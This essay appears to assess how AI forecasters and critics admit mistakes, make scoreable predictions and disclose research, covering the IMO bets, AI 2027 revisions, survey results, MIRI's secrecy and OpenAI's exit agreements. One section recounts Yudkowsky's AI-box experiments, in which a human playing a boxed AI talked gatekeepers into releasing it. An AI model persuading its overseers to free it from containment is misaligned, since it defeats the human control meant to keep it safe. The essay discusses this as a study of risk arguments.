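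Matthews gives an unusually specific explanation for his change of mind. In 2015 he had reasoned that if AI was such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening, so he concluded there was little to worry about. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. He also admits to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination.

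In 2015, Matthews treated the lack of expert consensus about AI as evidence against the danger. Anderson would have told him to suspend judgment, which would have served him better.

He has changed his opinion and also how he responds to forecasts he doubts. He says he would once have dismissed a forecast of 30% annual economic growth. He still finds such forecasts hard to believe, but he now listens to the argument. He volunteered this admission, and it covers all four points.

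There are two reasons to be cautious about Matthews's reversal. First, he now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds a great deal of work on AI risk. He discloses this, but it makes convenient a change of mind that would have been awkward for a skeptical journalist. Second, his evidence supports only part of his conclusion. He says he trusts the people who predicted "transformative AI and associated dangers" much more than he did. He cites their accurate forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and a projection of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment for 2026, when the real figure is on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion. Those forecasts show that the group understood how quickly AI would grow, but they aren't evidence for its beliefs about loss of control.

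Matthews is partly aware of this. He says his mistake was refusing to consider that AI could become hugely important, not failing to adopt the group's exact views on AI's dangers, which its members don't agree on. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation often turned out badly. In 2015 an outsider would have had trouble telling which of the two groups to believe.

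### Changing one's mind about danger

Most of these admissions are about capabilities, partly because predictions about capabilities can be tested. Someone who wrongly predicted whether a model would pass a test has a definite error to admit. Questions about danger are much harder to settle before a catastrophe happens.

People tend to become more worried about AI when it becomes more capable. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this happening each time a company releases an impressive model. He thinks the reaction makes sense for people whom the model surprised, but is a sign of muddled thinking in anyone who expected it, because a person who can predict becoming more worried should be more worried already.

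For example, suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. The reader also sees an 80% chance of a much better model next year, and thinks that seeing it would raise the estimate to 20%. Even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, these beliefs imply that it should already be at least 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, rather than 5%.

By this standard, an admission about danger should say what was surprising and why it bears on danger. Wright offers one such explanation. In 1983 he assumed, as most of the field did, that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Language models have learned them from text, and have also picked up abilities nobody planned, including some skill at inferring what people are thinking. Wright argues that this undermines LeCun's view, as Wright describes it, that researchers understand their models too well to face any large, dark surprises.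 It does weaken that reassurance. But an unplanned ability can be harmless or useful, as the ability to write computer code was, so surprises alone don't show that a model will have dangerous goals.

Marcus is a clearer example of someone changing his mind about danger. In May 2025 he debated Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, and argued that human extinction was vanishingly unlikely because people are resourceful and spread across the planet, and because AI was unlikely to be malicious any time soon. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus names that conversation and his position in it. He changed his mind because of the possibility that power, recklessness, incompetence and indifference would come together, which is mostly a worry about the people who control AI.

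He had just argued the opposite in public, so this was a real concession. He did not become a risk proponent, and by September 2026 he was again attacking the focus on the end of the world. The two positions are compatible if his estimate of the risk rose from almost zero but remained quite small.

| Admission | Names the claim | Dates it | Explains the mistake | Changes a current view | Volunteered or forced | Subject |
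|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd on his forecasts, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Volunteered | Capabilities |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Forced | Capabilities |
| Hinton on how near AI was, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Volunteered | Mainly capabilities |
| Bengio on how near AI was, 2023 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Volunteered | Mainly capabilities |
| Matthews on AI risk work, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Volunteered | Mainly capabilities |
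| Marcus on extinction, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Volunteered | Danger |

Counting the admissions in this table by side would be misleading, because these are well-known cases, not a random sample. AI has also recently moved faster than most people expected, which gives people who doubted it more to admit. And people who make bold claims have more occasions to admit error than cautious people do. Hinton had to answer for his prediction about radiologists because he had given a number of years. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus lists the claims he made in a famous 2022 essay. The first is that "scale was not everything", which no result could easily contradict.

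According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI released a large set of new results on October 6, 2026. The next day, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company had revealed nothing about its method or how often it failed. He thought the system could be a legitimate step toward artificial general intelligence, but might equally be a clever trick that works only where a computer can check the answer.

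The complaint about secrecy is fair, and Marcus left open a possibility that would count against him. But his remarks don't mention Schmidt's forecast. He wrote them in a hurry before a flight, so the omission is a missed opportunity but not enough to grade him on.

### Admissions that help the speaker

Skeptics can object that many of these admissions do nothing to weaken the risk proponents' case. Proponents who admit that they expected AI too late are also saying that the danger is closer than they thought. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so each forecast that proved too slow makes his main thesis look better. The same applies to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researcher volunteers "a key place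 where I was wrong" and now expects progress in 2026 to be faster than in 2025, not slower as before.

The objection is right that such admissions reveal little. Suppose that conscientious people admit 70% of their errors, whether the admission helps or hurts them, while self-serving people admit 60% of their errors when it helps them and only 10% when it hurts them. A reader who starts at even odds should raise the chance that a speaker is conscientious to only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 54%, after a helpful admission, but to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%, after a damaging one. These rates are invented, but any similar gap gives a similar result.

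Skeptics make convenient admissions too. Marcus, for example, has admitted an error that doesn't affect his main argument, writing that he was "flat out wrong about investors" while maintaining that his technical predictions were largely on target (Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*).

Whether an admission is convenient depends on the person's position when they made it. Hinton's statement that AI is closer than he thought supports his views today, but in 2023 he was a Google researcher who had spent his career on neural networks, and he was warning that his own work might be dangerous. That was a hard admission to make, even though he later became famous for it. Marcus's statement on extinction was hard in a similar way, because he was conceding a point to people he had been arguing against.

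An admission can be convenient and still be true, so readers can look for signs that the person checks for errors in both directions. Todd does this to some extent, noting that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Hinton has now admitted that he expected AI too soon in radiology and too late in general. His admissions suggest candor, but they are also a reason not to put much weight on any particular date he gives.

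Critics also affect how easy it is to admit a change of mind. After the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the world had been building around a fantasy and that a White House adviser was angry at having been misled. Two of the forecasters moved their dates earlier again in early 2026, as FutureSearch records. Marcus was entitled to point out the delay, but if critics treat every revision as a confession of fraud, forecasters will have good reason to stop publishing them.

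## Predictions and bets that can be scored

Because the *AI 2027* forecasters had published dates, Marcus could complain that they had changed them. A scoreable prediction needs a definite event, a deadline and a way to settle disputes without relying on the forecaster's word. A probability helps too, because "likely" might mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another.

Bets usually have most of these, since a stake makes people careful about wording. A forum user describes a typical one in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest of very hard problems for secondary-school students. The two bettors took most of their terms from a question on a forecasting site, dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and asked Zvi Mowshowitz to decide the result if they disagreed.

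### How the Brier score works

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to say what they think. Someone who believes an event has a 16% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.16 × 0.84² + 0.84 × 0.16², or about 0.134. If the same person says 1% to sound sure, the expected score worsens to about 0.157. Giving a probability above 16% also worsens it.

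### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a question on which their views of AI progress implied different odds. They staked their reputations, rather than money, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had given only a lower limit, "at least 16%", so Christiano invited him to name a higher number and then treated his answer as exactly 16%.

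In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants about AI reaching gold level at the Olympiad. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for the two groups.

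| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |

Yudkowsky did best, but a forecast of 50% would have scored better than all four. One question isn't enough to show that any of them forecasts badly, because events with an 8% chance should happen 8% of the time. The table also doesn't compare proponents with skeptics, since Yudkowsky and Christiano both worry about AI and the tournament's groups held mixed views.

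Even this fairly precise question had an unclear deadline. In a comment preserved in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that people were confusing the end of 2025 with the start of that year's contest. He and Yudkowsky had both mentioned the end of the year early in their conversation. Christiano preferred the stricter deadline but later confirmed that the prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

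Christiano also took the rare step of saying in advance how he would change his mind. If AI won, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would make a smaller change if AI won in only some years and could not solve the hardest problem, which he gave it a 4% chance of solving. The latter outcome occurred, since the systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6.

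Christiano proposed to give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for a win, because Yudkowsky's 16% was twice his own 8% and a bit is one doubling. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. He warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two men had looked for a bet on deeper questions, such as whether progress would be continuous, but had not found one.

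### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including three more about AI test scores. For those three and the Olympiad question, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the four are scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58.

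Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This may be partly because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.6 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters tended to expect less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

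Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The median forecast did better than most individuals and perhaps slightly better than "nothing will change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

An earlier experiment found the same weakness. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

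Todd reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 after comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

Some of the forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which earned him a Brier score of 0.86.

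Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least well supported, because he scores a list of his own forecasts but not of theirs. One exception to it is Elon Musk, who guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025 (Marcus 2025). The cautious forecasters were right on one subject, the economy. Most people, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and it has had little.

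People who worry about AI have also forecast slow progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and when developers would have it. Her central date was in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traces most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year in her model instead of 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

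Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Because she published each assumption separately, a later analyst could replace the wrong ones and get a date of about 2030. A forecast that AI was decades away, with no stated assumptions, would have been just as wrong, and nobody could have corrected it this way.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

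*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario running from mid-2025 to the end of the decade, with numbers for quantities such as company revenue and the length of task AI could complete. In it, AI systems that outperform the best human programmers appear in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo already had a good reputation for this kind of work. Alexander, his co-author on the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period.

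The year in the title of AI 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year for the arrival of superhuman AI. Many readers took it as the stronger claim that superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of that year is only 25%. The chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median year.

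AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have held since 2018 for when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Some are reconstructed from old remarks.

| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
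| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Outsiders thought from the beginning that the scenario was too fast. The group had asked forecasters at FutureSearch to study and adapt its model. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) explains that their median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman programmer was 2032 because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. *AI 2027* published this dissenting forecast alongside its own team's. Marcus called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and its logic thin, though he gave it a very small chance of coming true.

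In July 2025 Lifland pushed his median forecast back by two years, partly because of corrections to the team's model. Kokotajlo moved his in August and again in November, when he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Several newspapers then reported that the group had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. They had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The forecasters admit that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

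Marcus announced that AGI was not coming in 2027 or in President Trump's second term, "and never was". He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", which implies closer to even odds of arrival this decade. Marcus also treated the forecasters' reduced confidence in 2027 as if it had settled the prediction, although 2027 had not happened yet.

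Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Another way of averaging the same data gave 75% or 84%, but they thought it less reliable and used 65% as their headline figure. In July, they raised that figure to about 75% as more data arrived. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

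The forecast dates began moving earlier again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of programming task that AI can complete. The forecasters had assumed that this length doubled every five and a half months, but it was now doubling every four. At the faster rate, it grows eightfold in a year instead of about four and a half times. FutureSearch brought its date forward by only one year, to 2031.

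In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but wrote that relying on METR's measure had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could automate a programmer's job, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend would curve upward.

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

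Lifland and colleagues openly say that the news was unlikely under their own model. They calculate that AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. METR is uncertain, though, and would not be surprised if the true overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

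Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also complained that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since the AI companies had been describing the acceleration. This is a fair criticism of a group whose forecast dates had hardly moved in August.

Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project meet the marker for scoreable predictions more clearly than anyone else in the comparison group. They publish probabilities, define each milestone, keep old forecasts available and grade themselves. Kokotajlo's forecast moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to 2027 within twenty months, although the milestones differ slightly. These swings are a reason not to plan around any one of their dates. Neither the postponement nor the return to 2027 proves Marcus right or wrong.

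### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky has been forecasting for much longer, and in 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel takes AI risk very seriously and objected only to people adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom out of deference to him.

Two of his examples are forecasts that plainly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

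Garfinkel's other examples depend more on interpretation. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a few programmers with modest computers have a key insight and their AI rapidly rewrites itself. He thought it plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Modern AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better, although neither man foresaw deep learning. The prediction of a sudden leap has not been settled.

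Garfinkel was unusually frank about the limits of his review. He called his examples "cherry-picked", said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, admitted he had not read some of the works he cited, and gave about a 50% chance that he would need to correct something.

Yudkowsky did not have time to check the draft. He had already disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, which covers both clear failures but not the debate with Hanson. Garfinkel found the disavowal incomplete because, as he read it, Yudkowsky had explained why he was slow to see the danger of AI but not why he had been so confident about dates. Defenders replied in the discussion that Yudkowsky and Hanson had both recognized the importance of AI-like technology remarkably early, and that Hanson had made worse mistakes. One proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his worldview a good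 deal of weight.

His later record is better. His Olympiad forecast beat Christiano's. He also argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find a new approach if the existing one was too slow. No such approach has been necessary, so he was right that the dates were too late but only partly right about why.

His main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, has no date and cannot be proven wrong unless someone builds it. He therefore gets "partly met" for scoreable predictions.

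### Marcus, LeCun and Brooks

Marcus publishes predictions every year and grades them himself, which few commentators on either side do. For 2024 he claimed seven correct out of seven. A critic he had asked to check them gave him about three and a quarter.

They disagreed most usefully about Marcus's forecast of "no massive advance", which he had tied to the absence of GPT-5 or a disappointing version of it. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year. But it did introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the critic considered those a massive advance. Marcus protested that he had named an explicit yardstick and met it. On the wording, I think he—

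was right, because a forecaster who names a test is entitled to be judged by it. His prediction of "modest" corporate adoption had no such test. The critic thought adoption had been among the fastest in history, while Marcus didn't count companies that were only trying AI out.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. This record is less impressive than it looks. One prediction was that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025, and the *AI 2027* forecasters did not expect it that year either. Someone who gave it a 5% chance would get a Brier score (the squared error of the forecast) of 0.0025, and someone who gave it 1% would get 0.0001, so the prediction barely distinguishes between them. Scoring other predictions, such as whether AI agents turned out to be "reliable", depends on Marcus's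 own judgment.

He predicted, among other things, that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", and that AI would become an election issue for the first time that year. The last prediction came true. He also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell, so rising valuations could not count against him.

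Marcus's best-known claim is the title of his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It has no deadline and no measure of what would count as a wall, so readers can't tell which results would have persuaded him that he was wrong. The best score on FrontierMath, the test of very hard mathematics that Todd misjudged, rose from 2% when forecasters began predicting 2025's results to 94% in September 2026. That progress looks like evidence against a wall, but Marcus can say he meant the limits of making models bigger. He also counts the rise of hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with older methods, in his favor.

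Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is much easier to score. They agreed on a list of difficult tasks and bet on how many AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025. He later reported that none had, and that perhaps none had managed any. He gets "partly met" for scoreable predictions because he sets deadlines and returns to them, but he often doesn't specify the test and almost never gives a probability.

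LeCun has tended to predict what language models will never do. A single counterexample can refute such a prediction, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that an object resting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations. LeCun can reply that a correct answer in words is not an understanding of physics, but that claim differs from his original prediction.

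In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason for pessimism. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time. If each has a chance *e* of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 pieces has almost no chance. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can't notice and correct a mistake. Reasoning models routinely do both, and AI has since produced long proofs that would be practically impossible if no mistake could be corrected.

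LeCun also gets "partly met". His claims were definite enough to test, unlike many people's, but he gave no dates or probabilities. A "never" scored as a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, if the event happens.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and capability skeptic outside the comparison group, does this better than either of them. He made a set of dated predictions in 2018 and has scored them every January since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), the latest installment, includes sections near the top on what he nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier. It also includes new predictions about self-driving cars, humanoid robots and language models.

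### Forecasts about danger

Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI can do. Accurate forecasters disagree about how dangerous AI is, so skill at these forecasts is not a guide to the danger. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate. These results don't show that either side forecasts better, and they are weak evidence because most of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI.

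In a more relevant survey, conducted at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the forecasts with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organizers. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, so their results are a fair sample of how well people worried about AI predict its progress.

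| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, but their forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

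Lifland and Ege Erdil of Mechanize disagree less about how fast models will improve on these tests than about what those gains imply about their broader abilities. Erdil has argued that it will take decades to get from high scores on these tests to machines that can do everything people do. Test scores are also not direct evidence about whether such machines would turn on anyone.

The survey's most direct questions about danger were whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of about 0.26, practically the same as for answering 50% each time. The forecasters had underestimated how much models would help people without expert training to make weapons. These forecasts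 test foresight about hazards, but a company's rating measures what a model could help someone do, not how the model itself would behave.

Betting on extinction hardly works, because nobody could collect. One remedy is for the skeptic to pay in advance, for example by giving the proponent $100 today in return for $200 in ten years if the world is still here. That is a loan at about 7% a year. A proponent who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead, since the bank couldn't collect after an extinction either. Refusing the bet therefore reveals little about how worried the proponent is. Christiano ran into a similar problem when he tried to design a bet with Yudkowsky on whether fast economic growth would come before the end of the world. Yudkowsky could win only when the end was already close, which Christiano called "kind of unsatisfying".

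People who make no forecasts should be graded "no record". On the Olympiad question, they look better than every forecaster in the table, but they might have said 1% or 60%, and readers can't tell which. Giving them credit for that would reward people for keeping their expectations vague. A fairer contest would give everyone the same list of questions and enter 50% for anyone who declined to answer.

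Some of the disputants have already volunteered for something like that. Marcus's forecast of no artificial general intelligence, his bet with Brundage, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI research all come due by the end of 2027. If top experts still outperform AI then, a forecaster who gave AI a 65% chance of matching them will score 0.42, and one who gave it 35% will score 0.12. If AI has matched them, those two scores will be reversed, and a forecaster who gave it 5% will score 0.90.

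## Secrecy, unpublished research and financial interests

Outsiders can't check research that an organization doesn't publish. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then directed, announced that it would stop publishing most of its new results.

### MIRI's closed research

Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because staff expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI could also show a finding only to chosen groups, such as other closed safety teams.

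One reason for the secrecy was that a theory meant to make AI controllable might also help people make it more powerful. Soares compared MIRI's ideas to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, which makes computation more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing an idea like that would be safe. Probability theory doesn't classify pictures by itself, but researchers relied on it when they developed machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's ideas could turn out to be like either one, and that nobody could tell which in advance.

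His other reasons were more about speed. Researchers reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. Explaining half-finished work also took time, and he doubted that outsiders would get much out of it.

Soares also listed drawbacks, which he expected to be "substantial". MIRI would find it harder to recruit, outside researchers could not build on or criticize its results, and donors would have trouble judging whether the work deserved support.

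Outsiders knew that MIRI's main project was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, and that the team wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell. They did not know the methods or results. MIRI nevertheless invited engineers to join, and Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The summary in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, mentioning "less concrete progress than we expected".

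Soares meets the marker for admitting errors. He reported a failure that outsiders could not have discovered, and MIRI reassigned or parted with staff because of it. But readers can't help him choose between his three explanations, and only the second suggests that alignment is especially hard. Suppose a project this ambitious would fail 99% of the time if alignment is extremely hard and 90% of the time if it is only fairly hard. After hearing that the project failed, a reader who started at even odds between the two should put the probability that alignment is extremely hard at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. People who saw how it failed might learn much more, but they can't pass that on without showing the work.

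MIRI continued to publish some theory, including new mathematical models of agents, but warned that this public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Yudkowsky and Soares receive a rating of "partly met" for opening their work to scrutiny because anyone can read and criticize their argument that AI would lead to human extinction, but not the research behind part of their pessimism about solving alignment.

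### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky had withheld evidence before, in a smaller case. Some people argued that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its builders sealed it in a computer and only exchanged text with it. In 2002 he set out to show that it might persuade someone to release it. He played the AI in online conversations, and a volunteer who felt sure they would never release it played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason, and Yudkowsky could not offer a real payment.

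He persuaded the first two volunteers to let him out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he described three later games played for money. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The players in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments agreed to publish only the outcome. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read the winning argument and say they would have answered it differently. This reason has nothing to do with whether the argument was dangerous to publish, and it isn't a good one, because some of those people might have been right.

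If the players reported the results honestly, three wins are enough to refute the claim that a determined gatekeeper can never give in, but they don't show why these gatekeepers did. Yudkowsky may have found a weakness in human judgment that a real AI could exploit. Or he may have argued that a surprising result would make the public take AI risk seriously, which might sway a sympathetic volunteer but would be useless to a real AI. Only the transcripts could show which he did. He published the rules, so other people could repeat the game, and for that reason the experiments count as "partly met" for opening work to scrutiny.

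### When danger justifies silence

Anderson considers it a warning sign when someone refuses, without good reason, to share data or methods. Danger is a good reason if the speaker can separate the dangerous part from the claim others are supposed to accept. For example, a critic of Gopal and colleagues' hackathon study didn't need a recipe for the 1918 influenza virus to notice that the study had no control group.

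MIRI's policy mostly passes this test, because in 2018 MIRI wasn't asking the public to believe anything based on its undisclosed results. But it was asking engineers to change jobs based on those results, and the only people who could see the evidence had misjudged the research's prospects.

The case for keeping the failed project private is also weaker now, by Soares's own reasoning. He wrote in 2018 that the risk of helping other developers mattered less if deep learning was already close to producing human-level AI, since MIRI's ideas would then come too late to influence it. Deep learning has advanced enormously since then. MIRI has probably erred toward caution before. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that it "tried paranoidly" to make sure that an earlier result about uncertainty in mathematics wasn't dangerous, although the result involved no practical engineering.

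The defense fails when someone bases a confident public conclusion on evidence that nobody else may see, because a person who had misread worthless evidence would say that they can't explain, just as a person with excellent evidence would.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to shares. *Vox* then reported that his signature was on documents that allowed the company to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it released former employees from the promise.

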